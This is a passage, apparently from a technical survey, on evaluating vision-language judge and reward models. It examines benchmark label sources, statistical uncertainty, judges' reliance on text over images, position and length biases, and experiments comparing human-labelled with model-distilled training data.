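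Both teams used labelled benchmarks to make training decisions. Lin and colleagues kept training until scores on VL-RewardBench or Multimodal RewardBench stopped improving. Their final scores may therefore be slightly too high, especially since the VL-RewardBench average changed by three to seven points between rounds. Li and colleagues used Multimodal RewardBench to choose the layer, and treat only their results on the other benchmarks as independent evidence.

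Choosing a layer takes far fewer labels than training a judge, because there are only a few dozen options and several neighbouring layers work about equally well. The layer twelve below the top worked best for Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen3-VL-32B and GLM-4.1V-9B, which is from another model family. A developer without labelled pairs could start there, though the smaller Qwen models did better with layers closer to the top.

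## What the tests of judge models measure

What a judge's accuracy on a benchmark means depends on who supplied the labels and how the researchers chose the pairs.

### Where the labels come from

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) contains 5,211 pairs of outputs. For 2,790 pairs, the label comes from existing answers or code rather than new human judgments. In the 1,200 VQA pairs, the better output is the correct option or number, and the worse one is a wrong option or number that the researchers generated. These outputs include no explanation to assess, so a judge succeeds by answering the question itself. Another 508 pairs ask about a person's status or job from a photograph, for example whether the person is rich or poor. The better answer is always "unclear", so a judge that always prefers that word gets full marks on these pairs without using the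 photograph.

Experts, paid $250 an hour, helped to label the other 2,421 pairs. For long captions and open-ended instructions, three experts marked each response as correct or incorrect and said which was better. A pair tests correctness if the majority found only one response correct, and preference otherwise. Only 654 pairs, or 13% of the benchmark, test preference, although human labels should have the clearest advantage over an answer key in matters of taste.

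For questions on mathematics and expert knowledge, the team had one model answer each question ten times and paired a right answer with a wrong one. Experts then read the reasoning behind the right answers, and the team dropped about 40% of the samples because that reasoning was flawed. Labeling by final answer alone would have marked many poorly reasoned responses as the better ones.

GPT-4o scored 87.2% on the VQA pairs but only 62.6% on the correctness of long responses, most of which are captions. The overall score is therefore a poor measure of how well a model judges captions. It also depends on which pairs a paper uses. GPT-4o scored 71.5% on the full set and 72.8% on the 4,711 pairs that the team could release.

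For *VL-RewardBench*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) looked for pairs that current models find hard. They started with five existing collections, whose labels came from GPT-4V, user votes, human corrections, planted errors and an automated check of single claims. Four small VLMs judged each pair three times, and the team kept the 3,785 pairs that all four got wrong. Team members then checked these by hand, at about 65 seconds per pair, and kept only 932, so many of the small models' apparent mistakes were wrong labels or unclear cases.

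The remaining 318 of the benchmark's 1,250 pairs concern reasoning. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the responses, GPT-4o drafted the labels, and the team checked them against known answers. On a sample of 100 pairs, the checkers' agreement averaged a Cohen's kappa of 0.70, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Many judges score below 50% on VL-RewardBench because its pairs were selected to be hard. Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the four models used to filter the pairs, scores 19.1% on the hallucination pairs. On randomly chosen pairs from the same mix of tasks, Gemini models score above 95%. VL-RewardBench therefore measures a judge's accuracy on hard pairs and can't be used to estimate its error rate in ordinary use.

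The filtering can also exaggerate the benefit of training. Another of the filters was a version of LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the model from which LLaVA-Critic-7B and MM-RLHF's reward model were trained. Even if training had only made the model's verdicts random, its score would have risen towards 50%. LLaVA-Critic's pointwise training raised accuracy by 14.7 points, to 52.9%, but only part of that gain may reflect better judgment.

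For *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), six members of the team labelled about 17,000 responses to images from 14 data sets, including photographs, charts and mathematics problems. How well GPT-4V appeared to judge depended on the form of the test. It agreed with the labellers on 77.3% of pairs without ties and on 63.6% when ties counted. When it scored single responses from 1 to 5, the correlation with their scores was only 0.490.

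*Multimodal RewardBench 2* by Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025) mostly concerns generated images, but one of its four tasks has 1,000 pairs of reasoned answers to questions about images. In each pair, the better response has the correct answer and reasoning that three annotators all found free of major errors. The worse one has either a wrong answer or a right answer with reasoning that all three found seriously flawed. GPT-4o scored 51.9% on this task, barely above chance, and GPT-5 scored 70.2%. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) introduced M-JudgeBench, which also tests whether judges can find errors in reasoning steps.

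The table compares these tests with Flickr8K's expert grades, which represent the human-rated caption sets. The scores are among the highest published for each test, but newer models may do better.

| Test | Size | Source of the labels | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal RewardBench | 5,211 pairs | Existing answers and code (54%), experts (46%) | 79.3% (student in *DT2IT-MRM*) |
| VL-RewardBench | 1,250 pairs | Existing human and AI labels or GPT-4o drafts, with human checks | 83.5% (student in *DT2IT-MRM*) |
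| MLLM-as-a-Judge | About 17,000 responses | Six members of the team | 77.3% (GPT-4V, pairs without ties) |
| Multimodal RewardBench 2, reasoning | 1,000 pairs | Known answers and three annotators | At least 74% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Flickr8K | 5,822 captions | Expert grades | Correlation of 0.602 (metric by Gomes and colleagues) |

### When the judge and the labels share a source

A judge distilled from GPT-4o learns GPT-4o's tendencies. If GPT-4o also helped to label the test, some of those tendencies may count as correct answers. GPT-4o drafted the labels for VL-RewardBench's reasoning pairs and scored 70.5% on them, ahead of Gemini 1.5 Pro at 64.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 62.3%. On the hallucination pairs, whose labels came from elsewhere, Gemini led GPT-4o by 72.5% to 67.6%. These results are consistent with GPT-4o benefiting from having drafted the labels, but it may simply have been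 better at reasoning.

The human checks limit the problem. When only one response matched the known answer, that answer decided the label. GPT-4o's preferences could still influence the label when both responses were correct, because the checkers then chose the more complete and logical one while reviewing GPT-4o's draft.

Test pairs can also come from a judge's training data. Li and colleagues, who trained the linear head on edited captions, examined the 326 VL-RewardBench pairs that overlap with RLAIF-V. Models fine-tuned on RLAIF-V got 80% of these pairs right, compared with 60% to 64% for models that had never seen the data. On the other 921 pairs, the fine-tuned models had no lead. VLFeedback and RLHF-V both supplied candidates for VL-RewardBench and training data for LLaVA-Critic, so it is worth checking whether any of the same pairs are in both sets.

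Judges trained on human labels can have a similar advantage on test data from the same annotators, as MM-RLHF's reward model and Polos did. This is useful to a team that wants a judge to apply its own guidelines, but misleading if readers mistake it for general skill.

Tests with known answers avoid most of this, but only some questions have them. A judge's source can also still affect its results on these tests. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini generated many of the responses in Multimodal RewardBench, so as judges they rate some of their own responses and may overrate them.

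### How far chance can move a score

If the pairs in a test are independent, the standard error of an accuracy p measured on n pairs is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

MM-RLHF's own test has 170 pairs. If a judge's accuracy on it is 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/170), or about 3 points, so the 95% range is about 74% to 86%.

However, those pairs are not independent, because many share a prompt, and a judge that misreads the prompt's image may get several of them wrong. A common correction multiplies the standard error by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of pairs per prompt and ρ is the correlation between results for the same prompt. If the 170 pairs come from 46 prompts, m is about 3.7. With an assumed ρ of 0.5, the standard error rises from 3.1 to 4.7 points.

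GPT-4o's score on VL-RewardBench has a standard error of about 1.3 points across all 1,250 pairs and 3.7 points on the 183 general questions alone. A five-point difference between two judges on the general questions could therefore easily be due to chance.

Li and colleagues calculated that the 32B linear head's lead of 6.6 points over GPT-4o on VL-RewardBench is 3.6 times the standard error of the difference, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. They would need 13 times as many pairs to establish the half-point lead on Multimodal RewardBench at two standard errors.

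These calculations treat the judges as if they were tested on separate sets of pairs. When both judge the same pairs and the individual verdicts are available, the comparison can be more precise, because only the pairs on which one is right and the other wrong affect the difference. Suppose that on 1,250 pairs, judge A alone is right on 100 and judge B alone on 70. A leads by 2.4 points, with a standard error of about √170/1,250, or 1.0 point. Without the individual verdicts, the standard error would be about 1.9 points for judges with accuracies around 65%, and the same lead would be inconclusive. Li and colleagues had to use the less precise method because the benchmark papers don't publish verdicts for each pair.

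Standard errors don't cover differences in how teams run a test. Llama-3.2-11B averaged 42.8% across the three categories of VL-RewardBench in Li, Wei and colleagues' evaluation but 38.3% in Lin and colleagues'. Scores also change with the number of verdicts per pair. GPT-4o's category average rose from 60.3% with one verdict to 62.7% with a majority vote over seven, while Qwen2-VL-72B lost 1.7 points when the number of verdicts went from one to five.

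### Overall accuracy and the category mean

GPT-4o scores 65.8% on VL-RewardBench overall and 62.4% when the scores for the benchmark's three categories are averaged. The overall score depends mostly on the hallucination pairs because there are so many of them.

Comparing one judge's overall accuracy with another's category mean can create a lead or hide one. The 32B linear head's overall accuracy of 72.4% is 10 points above GPT-4o's category mean, but its lead is at most 6.6 points when both judges are scored on the same measure. Judges that are weak on hallucination instead have a lower overall accuracy than category mean. LLaVA-OneVision-7B, for example, has an overall accuracy of 29.6% and a category mean of 36.5%.

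Li, Wei and colleagues recommend the category mean because the categories differ so much in size. It is less precise, since 183 general questions count as much as 749 hallucination pairs, and GPT-4o's standard error grows from about 1.3 to 1.6 points. Neither average suits every purpose, and a team that needs a caption judge will learn more from the hallucination score than from an average that gives college-level exam questions and mathematics a third of the weight.

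### Judging with the image removed

A judge model can score almost as high without the image as with it, so a high score does not prove that the judge used the image. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, tested six VLMs as judges with and without the image. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, removing the image lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 66.5% to 65.5%. No model lost as much as 3 points, and LLaVA-1.6-34B gained a point. On VL-RewardBench, the losses ranged from 1.9 to 4.0 points.

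If a judge can reach 65% on a test from the text alone, the text contains many clues to the label. One clue is how informative an answer is, meaning how much it adds to a minimal reply in facts, explanations or context. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o decide which answer in each pair was more informative, without showing it the image. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, people had preferred the less informative answer in only 32% of pairs.

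The team measured informativeness bias as a judge's accuracy when people preferred the more informative answer, minus its accuracy when they preferred the less informative one. For GPT-4o, the difference was 59 points. Together with its overall accuracy, this implies that it was right on about 85% of the pairs in which people preferred the more informative answer and about 26% of the others. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of pair, it would score about 56%.

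In one example, the question asks for a park's name, which the image doesn't show. A judge preferred an answer that invented a name, although the same model, asked directly, said that the name could not be determined. Such judges can check the claim but don't do so when comparing answers. Zou and colleagues raised accuracy by up to 9.8% by having the judge first correct the candidate answers against the image and then compare the originals with the corrected text.

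### MM-JudgeBias

Accuracy on labelled pairs can't distinguish a judge that checks the image from one that guesses well. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) therefore measures how a judge's score changes when the input is altered. The judge scores an answer from 1 to 10 with its real question and image, then scores the same answer after the alteration. No one has to decide how good the answer is, so the test doesn't need verdicts from people or proprietary models as labels.

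The benchmark has 1,804 samples with material from 29 data sets. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions about images, and 12 people checked that the image was necessary to answer them. The judge's score should fall for the five types of alteration that remove or replace something essential, and stay the same for the other four, which change nothing that matters.

For alterations that should lower the score, the measure is Bias-Deviation (BD):

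BD = average of max(y − ŷ, 0)/(y − 1)

Here y is the original score and ŷ is the score after the alteration. BD excludes samples with an original score of 1, because their scores can't fall further. If a score falls from 9 to 7, BD is 2/8, or 0.25. If it falls from 9 to 1, BD is 1.

For harmless alterations, the measure is Bias-Conformity (BC), with S as the top of the scale:

BC = average of 1 − |y − ŷ|/max(y − 1, S − y)

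The same change from 9 to 7 gives a BC of 0.75, and an unchanged score gives 1. Higher is better on both measures. A judge that gave every answer a 7 would have a perfect BC but a BD of 0.

Lee, Park and Im tested 26 models, four of them both with and without extended reasoning. The models included Gemini, GPT and Claude models, open models from the Qwen and InternVL families, and two sizes each of the distilled judges LLaVA-Critic and Prometheus-Vision. The table gives the averages over all tested versions.

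| Bias type | Alteration | Measure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-dominance | A black image replaces the picture | BD | 0.287 |
| Image-dominance | The question is missing | BD | 0.317 |
| Response-dominance | The question is missing and the image is black | BD | 0.547 |
| Instruction-misalignment | An unrelated question replaces the real one | BD | 0.976 |
| Image-misalignment | An unrelated image replaces the real one | BD | 0.516 |
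| Detail-description | The question includes a detailed caption of the image | BC | 0.856 |
| Unnecessary-image | A text-only question comes with an unrelated image | BC | 0.905 |
| Visual-transformation | The image has different colours, rotation or sharpness | BC | 0.835 |
| Texture-insertion | The question or its keywords appear on the image | BC | 0.874 |

Judges almost always notice when an answer belongs to another question, which they can tell from the text. They react much less when the picture is missing or wrong. The averages also hide large differences between judges:

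| Judge | Black image | No question | Unrelated image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.912 | 0.278 | 0.955 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.680 | 0.589 | 0.959 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.211 | 0.296 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 0.238 | 0.266 | 0.452 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.147 | 0.121 | 0.250 |
| Prometheus-Vision-13B | 0.163 | 0.340 | 0.166 |

The distilled judges did poorly, but GPT-5.1 did too, so distillation can't be the only cause. The 72B version of LLaVA-Critic did worse than the 7B version on all three alterations, although it was steadier when the change was harmless.

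BD measures how far scores fall, so a value of 0.2 doesn't mean that a judge noticed the problem in 20% of cases. A follow-up experiment came closer to measuring how often judges notice a problem, by allowing three judges to answer "N/A" when they could not assess a response. With a black image, GPT-5 mini did so for 8.8% of responses, Qwen3-VL-8B for 16.1% and LLaVA-Critic-7B for 4.9%. All three scored more than 80% of the answers about a picture they couldn't see, and those scores fell by only 12% to 16% of the possible amount. When the question was missing, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-VL-8B abstained about half the time, but LLaVA-Critic-7B did so in only 3.9% of cases.

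Requiring a separate check of the question, image and response before the verdict improved BD for black images from 0.111 to 0.372 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.238 to 0.453 for LLaVA-Critic-7B. It also reduced stability under harmless changes, with GPT-5 mini's average BC falling from 0.916 to 0.889.

### Order and length

The same team tested five judges for position bias on 200 samples. Each judge compared two good responses in both orders, and the team measured how often it chose the same response both times. The results varied widely between judges. To test for verbosity bias, the team padded responses by hand with redundant sentences and counted how often each judge preferred the original. Judges did worse on this test than on the position test, and some strongly favoured the padded version.

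A benchmark's design determines whether these biases affect its scores. Showing the responses in a fixed order helped inflate R1-Reward's score. Hu and colleagues instead present each pair in both orders and count both verdicts, so a judge that always chooses the first response would get 50%.

VL-RewardBench gives little advantage to a judge that favours long answers, because the better response is longer about as often as it is shorter. But matching lengths doesn't remove the preference for informative answers, since even a short invented name can mislead a judge. When Zou and colleagues equalised answer lengths in MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4o's informativeness bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points.

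### What to test before relying on a judge

A team choosing a judge should first compare its verdicts with people's verdicts on the team's own images and prompts. If the judge's accuracy is about 80%, about 250 pairs from different prompts are enough to measure it to within 5 points. Having two or three people label each pair shows how often people agree with each other, which helps in interpreting the judge's errors. The labellers should not see the judge's verdicts before labelling.

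The same pairs can be used for two checks that need no further labels. Running each pair in both orders shows how many verdicts depend on position. Running it again without the image, and then with an unrelated image, shows how many depend on the image. If most verdicts stay the same without the image, either the judge does not use it or the text alone is enough to determine the answer. Pairs that differ in a single visible fact, such as whether a fence is red or blue, help distinguish these two cases.

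If the judge will select among a model's outputs, the team should test it on that model's outputs. Li, Wei and colleagues found correlations above 0.9 between VL-RewardBench accuracy and Best-of-N gains, but they used only six judges and measured the gains on MMMU-Pro, which also supplied questions for VL-RewardBench. The linear heads trained on edited captions showed no such relationship. In a useful trial, the team would sample perhaps eight or 16 outputs per prompt and compare the judge's choice with the model's default output, a random choice and, for questions with short answers, the most common answer. People should decide which choice is best, or the team should check the choices against known answers, because a second judge from the same family could make the same mistakes as the first.

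## Direct comparisons of human and distilled labels

Human-trained and distilled judges usually differ not only in the source of their labels but also in their base models, the questions and answers they are trained on, and the form of their verdicts. Experiments that compare them directly remove some but not all of these other differences.

### Two judges improving the same model

Xiong and colleagues compared LLaVA-Critic, trained mostly on judgments from GPT-4o and GPT-4V, with LLaVA-RLHF's reward model, trained on human preferences. They used each judge to improve LLaVA-OneVision and tested the results.

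The images and questions came from LLaVA-RLHF. LLaVA-OneVision wrote five answers to each question, and LLaVA-Critic compared every answer with every other in both orders, which makes 20 comparisons. Each comparison produced a relative score a_ij, the score of answer j measured against answer i. The total for answer i was

r_i = Σ a_ki − Σ a_il

The first sum measures how well answer i did against the others, and the second how well the others did against it. The team paired the answers with the highest and lowest totals and trained LLaVA-OneVision on these preference pairs with direct preference optimisation. It repeated this cycle three times. In further runs, the judge was either the human-trained reward model or the untrained LLaVA-OneVision-7B. Higher scores are better on all six tests.

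| Model and judge | LLaVA-in-the-Wild | LLaVA-Wilder | WildVision-Bench | LiveBench | Video captions | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before training | 90.7 | 67.8 | 54.0 | 77.1 | 3.75 | 3.19 |
| 7B, untrained judge | 98.6 | 70.9 | 66.6 | 84.0 | 3.77 | 3.79 |
| 7B, human-trained judge | 97.5 | 70.3 | 64.1 | 83.1 | 3.84 | 4.01 |
| 7B, LLaVA-Critic-7B | 100.3 | 71.6 | 67.3 | 84.5 | 3.87 | 3.91 |
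| 72B, before training | 93.5 | 72.0 | 51.7 | 81.5 | 3.60 | 3.61 |
| 72B, human-trained judge | 103.2 | 75.2 | 65.2 | 86.2 | 3.85 | 3.67 |
| 72B, LLaVA-Critic-72B | 104.4 | 75.9 | 70.0 | 88.5 | 3.86 | 3.77 |

LLaVA-Critic beat the human-trained judge on all six tests with the larger model and on five of the six with the smaller one. The exception was MMHal-Bench, which measures hallucination. This result is consistent with how the human labels were made, since LLaVA-RLHF's annotators had chosen the answers with fewer hallucinations.

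The human labels are probably not the reason for the human-trained reward model's weaker results elsewhere. LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which was not trained as a judge, also beat it on four of the six tests. The reward model dates from 2023 and started from an older VLM. It was trained on about 10,000 human-labelled pairs, compared with LLaVA-Critic's 112,900 samples, and it gives each answer a single number instead of comparing two texts. LLaVA-Critic was also trained on much of the same human feedback, because 9,400 of its training pairs used LLaVA-RLHF's human labels.

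The tests favoured LLaVA-Critic because GPT models grade them, and LLaVA-Critic was trained on GPT-4o's scores under the grading prompts of four of them (LLaVA-in-the-Wild, LLaVA-Wilder, WildVision-Bench and MMHal-Bench). A model trained on LLaVA-Critic's judgments therefore learned to produce answers that GPT graders score highly. On LiveBench, whose prompt was not in the training data, LLaVA-Critic's lead was 1.4 points with the 7B model and 2.3 with the 72B model. On video captions, its lead was 0.03 and 0.01.

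Xiong and colleagues also compared several ways of improving an older model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. Human feedback from LLaVA-RLHF raised the model's score on LLaVA-in-the-Wild only from 63.4 to 63.7, while LLaVA-Critic raised it to 73.5, each using 9,400 prompts. Yet the same human-trained reward model had added 6.8 points to LLaVA-OneVision-7B, so its value depends heavily on the model being improved or on the training procedure. RLAIF-V, which uses feedback from an open VLM, reached 72.7 with 33,800 prompts. It also had by far the best score on MMHal-Bench, 3.04 compared with 2.07 for LLaVA-Critic.

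### MM-RLHF's 170-pair test

MM-RLHF found the opposite result when it compared LLaVA-Critic with its own human-trained judge. Both judges started from LLaVA-OneVision-7B and their training sets were similar in size, so neither factor explains the gap. But the questions, the answers and the design of the judge differed.

The first two columns of figures below come from Zhang and colleagues. The last two come from *DT2IT-MRM*, which re-ran LLaVA-Critic and lists published figures for the other two judges. ACC+ is the share of samples for which a judge ranks every pair correctly.

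| Judge | Pairs correct | ACC+ | Pairs correct, later figures | ACC+, later figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, untrained | 24% | 7% | – | – |
| LLaVA-Critic, scoring single answers | 45% | 17% | – | – |
| LLaVA-Critic, comparing two answers | 35% | 15% | – | – |
| LLaVA-Critic-8B | – | – | 74% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 50% | 58% | 26% |
| MM-RLHF reward model | 85% | 67% | 82% | 63% |

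Zhang and colleagues attribute LLaVA-Critic's low score to overfitting to its training data, which consisted mainly of conversations and everyday photographs. Some results support this. When comparing two answers, LLaVA-Critic got 54% of long-answer pairs right but only 23% of multiple-choice pairs. On 2,000 pairs from WildVision's arena, where users vote on chat answers, LLaVA-Critic-7B had agreed with people 72.2% of the time, close to GPT-4o's 73.4%.

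But a judge that had merely specialised in conversation should do well on long answers, and 54% is barely better than guessing. The later figures suggest a problem with the evaluation. *DT2IT-MRM* tested the 8B version of LLaVA-Critic, which is slightly weaker than the 7B version in Xiong and colleagues' tests, and found that it still got 74% of the pairs right. One possible reason for the lower scores is that ties were counted as errors, since LLaVA-Critic can declare a tie or give two answers the same score.

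The figures for GPT-4o also changed, so LLaVA-Critic is 29 points behind GPT-4o, its teacher, in one set of results and 16 points ahead in the other. The human-trained judge leads in both sets, but its lead over LLaVA-Critic shrinks from 40 points to 8, and an 8-point lead on 170 pairs could be due to chance.

The human-trained judge also had a home advantage, because the annotators behind its training data had labelled the test too.

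### The same judges on public benchmarks

VL-RewardBench and Multimodal RewardBench give a second view, since neither comes from the MM-RLHF annotators. The table uses the figures in *DT2IT-MRM*.

| Test and category | LLaVA-Critic-8B | MM-RLHF reward model | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench, general | 54.6% | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| VL-RewardBench, hallucination | 38.3% | 50.5% | 67.6% |
| VL-RewardBench, reasoning | 59.1% | 57.6% | 70.5% |
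| Multimodal RewardBench, correctness | 60.7% | 61.7% | 62.6% |
| Multimodal RewardBench, preference | 63.5% | 67.5% | 69.0% |
| Multimodal RewardBench, VQA | 33.2% | 76.8% | 87.2% |
| Multimodal RewardBench, safety | 58.1% | 92.9% | 74.8% |
| Multimodal RewardBench, overall | 48.9% | 67.1% | 70.8% |

On VL-RewardBench, the distilled judge, LLaVA-Critic, averages 50.7% across the three categories, and Zhang and colleagues' human-trained judge averages 51.0%. (*DT2IT-MRM* lists LLaVA-Critic's average as 44.0%, which doesn't match its category scores.) LLaVA-Critic was better on general questions, and the human-trained judge was better on hallucination. GPT-4o averaged well above both, although the human-trained judge had beaten it on Zhang and colleagues' own test.

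The human-trained judge beat LLaVA-Critic by 18 points on Multimodal RewardBench, mostly because of VQA and safety. LLaVA-Critic scored 33% on VQA, where guessing would have scored 50%, which suggests that it often gave no usable verdict. The human-trained judge led by only 1 point on correctness and 4 on preference, where experts labelled long captions and open-ended answers.

### Equal numbers of training pairs

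*DT2IT-MRM* makes a more controlled comparison. It trains Qwen3-VL-8B as a scalar reward model, using the same loss throughout, on existing preference collections and on random samples of the same size from its own pairs, which GPT-5.2 had labelled. The last column shows results on the 170-pair test.

| Training pairs | Source of the labels | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF's test |
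|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-RLHF, 50,000 | People | 51.2% | 75.7% | 94.7% |
| *DT2IT-MRM*, 50,000 | GPT-5.2 | 75.9% | 78.0% | 77.1% |
| RLAIF-V, 83,000 | Open VLM | 77.9% | 71.9% | 72.4% |
| *DT2IT-MRM*, 83,000 | GPT-5.2 | 76.3% | 79.1% | 76.5% |
| VLFeedback, 317,000 | GPT-4V | 63.4% | 74.9% | 81.8% |
| *DT2IT-MRM*, 317,000 | GPT-5.2 | 77.9% | 79.1% | 80.6% |

The first two rows show how much a judge can benefit when its test comes from the same source as its training data. The judge trained on MM-RLHF beat the one trained on GPT-5.2's labels by 17.6 points on MM-RLHF's own test but trailed it by 24.7 points on VL-RewardBench. *DT2IT-MRM* reports removing training samples that overlapped with the benchmarks, so shared guidelines and similar answers are a more likely cause than repeated pairs.

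The differences were smaller on Multimodal RewardBench. The human-labelled MM-RLHF pairs were 2.3 points behind GPT-5.2's and slightly ahead of VLFeedback, even though VLFeedback had more than six times as many pairs. On VL-RewardBench, VLFeedback was 12 points ahead of MM-RLHF, so the ranking of these two label sources depends on the benchmark.

Even this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. MM-RLHF and *DT2IT-MRM* differ in their questions and in the models that wrote the answers, and GPT-5.2 was given reference answers. *DT2IT-MRM* partly attributes MM-RLHF's weakness to the recognisable style of the stronger models that wrote many of its better answers. If that is right, having GPT-5.2 relabel MM-RLHF's pairs would leave much of the weakness, and having people relabel the *DT2IT-MRM* pairs might produce an excellent human-trained judge.

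### Ten data sets and one captioning model

*Bridging the Human-VLM Gap in Unwarranted Person Attribution Bias* (Madinei, Wen and Eckstein, 2026) compared preference datasets by training a captioning model rather than a judge. It studied captions that mention people who aren't in the picture. For example, a VLM shown a photograph of a laid table may write that someone is preparing a meal. On 664 images without people, 22 open VLMs mentioned a person in 48.8% of their captions, compared with 12.5% of human captions.

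The team trained Qwen3.5-9B with direct preference optimisation on random samples from nine public collections and on its own collection, NOBODY. Each sample had 5,844 pairs, except that RLHF-V had only 5,415 usable pairs, and the training settings were identical. The table shows the collections most relevant to comparing label sources. The win rate is how often another VLM, Qwen3.5-27B, preferred the trained model's caption to the original model's, counting only verdicts that stayed the same when the order of the captions was reversed.

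| Training pairs | Source of the labels | Captions mentioning an absent person | Win rate | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 64.8% | – | 27.3 |
| RLHF-V | Human corrections | 69.0% | 7.7% | 15.1 |
| VLFeedback | GPT-4V ratings | 64.0% | 44.5% | 29.5 |
| HSA-DPO | GPT-4 ratings of how serious errors are | 61.9% | 23.9% | 24.3 |
| RLAIF-V | Open VLM | 66.6% | 33.2% | 26.7 |
| NOBODY | Eight VLMs judging their own captions | 10.1% | 59.7% | 21.5 |

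Training on any of the nine public collections changed the share of captions that mention a person who is not in the image by at most five percentage points. RLHF-V was the only human-labelled collection, so its poor result is weak evidence about human labels in general. Training on it also cut the captions to about half their length, which may have reduced its wins with a VLM judge.

For NOBODY, the content of the caption pairs mattered far more than who had labelled them. Each of eight VLMs captioned a photograph normally, captioned it again with an instruction not to mention people, and chose between its two captions. When Madinei and colleagues replaced these choices with a fixed rule that always preferred the second caption, the trained model mentioned absent people in 13.1% of captions, only three points more than with the VLMs' choices. With randomly shuffled labels, the figure was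 67.6%. The labels still had to favour the right caption, but a simple rule could supply most of them once the pairs isolated the error.

### The same pairs judged by people and by VLMs

Madinei and colleagues also had people and the eight VLMs judge the same pairs of captions. Each pair contained a human caption and a Qwen3-VL-8B caption of the same length. For images without people, the human judges chose the Qwen caption in 34.5% of cases when neither caption mentioned a person, and in 20.2% when only the Qwen caption did.

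All eight VLMs showed the same preference, and more strongly. The rate at which Gemma-4-12B chose the VLM caption dropped from 25.9% to 1.3%, and Qwen3-VL-8B's rate dropped from 57.7% to 23.5%. These figures exclude verdicts that changed with the order of the captions.

If a judge were trained with the Bradley–Terry loss only on pairs in which only the VLM's caption mentions an absent person, the human verdicts would push the gap between the two captions' scores towards log(79.8/20.2), or about 1.4. Gemma's verdicts would push it towards log(98.7/1.3), or about 4.3. Judges trained on either set would rank the captions the same way, so their pairwise accuracy would be the same. But if a developer used their scores as rewards, the judge trained on Gemma's verdicts would penalise the mention about three times as heavily.

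People also chose the VLM's caption less often when it stated that a person was present (16.1% of cases) than when it only implied one, as in "ready for guests" (32.9%). The second figure is close to the 34.5% for captions that mention nobody. A label that records only the winner of each pair doesn't include the reason for the choice, and a judge needs many varied pairs to learn this distinction.

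### Mixed and routed labels

Many judges are trained on both human and distilled labels, but few experiments measure what each adds. Xiong and colleagues compared two versions of LLaVA-Critic-7B, one trained only on its pairwise comparisons, 38% of which people had labelled, and the other only on GPT-4o's scores. The first agreed with people 65.9% of the time and the second 66.4%. Because the two datasets also differ in format, the result is weak evidence about the effect of the human labels.

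*DT2IT-MRM* comes closer to a direct comparison, because the team added other projects' data to its own in two rounds. The first round added RLAIF-V, VLFeedback and POVID, which have no human preference labels; in POVID, GPT-4V planted errors in good answers. The second round added MM-RLHF and user votes from WildVision.

| Training data | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF's test |
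|---|---|---|---|
| Initial data | 79.1% | 79.3% | 84.7% |
| After the first round | 82.1% | 79.4% | 82.4% |
| After the second round | 83.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |

The human-labelled collections raised the score by 7 points on the test from MM-RLHF's annotators, by 1.4 points on VL-RewardBench and not at all on Multimodal RewardBench. These labels were not purely human, because the team had already filtered and corrected them.

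Routing mixes human and model labels more selectively, with a model labeling the easy pairs and people labeling the hard ones. *DT2IT-MRM* does something like the reverse, having VLMs vote on existing labels, including human ones, that conflict with its judge's output. Zhang and colleagues propose combining their reward model with human annotators but do not report testing this.

Any such scheme needs a way to identify hard pairs. One option is to check whether the verdict changes when the two outputs swap places. In Madinei and colleagues' study, it changed in 7% to 22% of pairs, depending on the VLM, so at those rates people would have to label that share of the data. However, this check misses mistakes that a model makes consistently. If a model always prefers a confident answer when a geometry problem has no solution, as GPT-4o did in one of MM-RLHF's examples, swapping the order won't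 reveal the error.

### What a clean experiment would hold fixed

To isolate the effect of the label source, researchers would have both people and a proprietary model label the same pairs of outputs for the same images and prompts. They would then train one judge on each set of labels, using the same base model, loss and treatment of ties, and including rationales for both judges or for neither. The test labels would come from known answers or from annotators who did not contribute to the training data, so that the test favored neither judge.

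None of the experiments above meets all these conditions. *DT2IT-MRM* kept the base model, the loss and the number of pairs the same, but used different pairs. Madinei and colleagues, and earlier the VLFeedback team, had people and models label the same pairs, but did not train a judge on each set of labels.

VLFeedback suggests the effect might be small. Its volunteers agreed with GPT-4V on 76% of pairs, the same rate as with each other. At that rate, a human-trained judge and a distilled one would get the same labels for 38,000 of 50,000 pairs, and so would two judges trained on labels from different people. The experiment therefore needs a third judge, trained on labels from a second group of people. If the two human-trained judges differ from each other as much as either differs from the distilled one, then replacing people with a model matters no more than replacing one group of annotators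 with another.

Human and distilled labels can also be compared fairly at equal cost instead of equal numbers of pairs. At the prices VLFeedback reports, $5,000 buys either 10,000 human-labelled samples or GPT-4V's ratings of the answers to 1.25 million instructions. A team with a fixed budget needs to know which of these trains the better judge, and it might be the GPT-4V ratings even if human labels are better at equal numbers of pairs.

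## Which biases a judge takes over from its source

A judge trained on biased labels learns the bias because training treats the labels as correct. A proprietary model may overrate its own text (self-preference bias), and people may favor longer or more confident answers.

### Twelve models grade each other's captions

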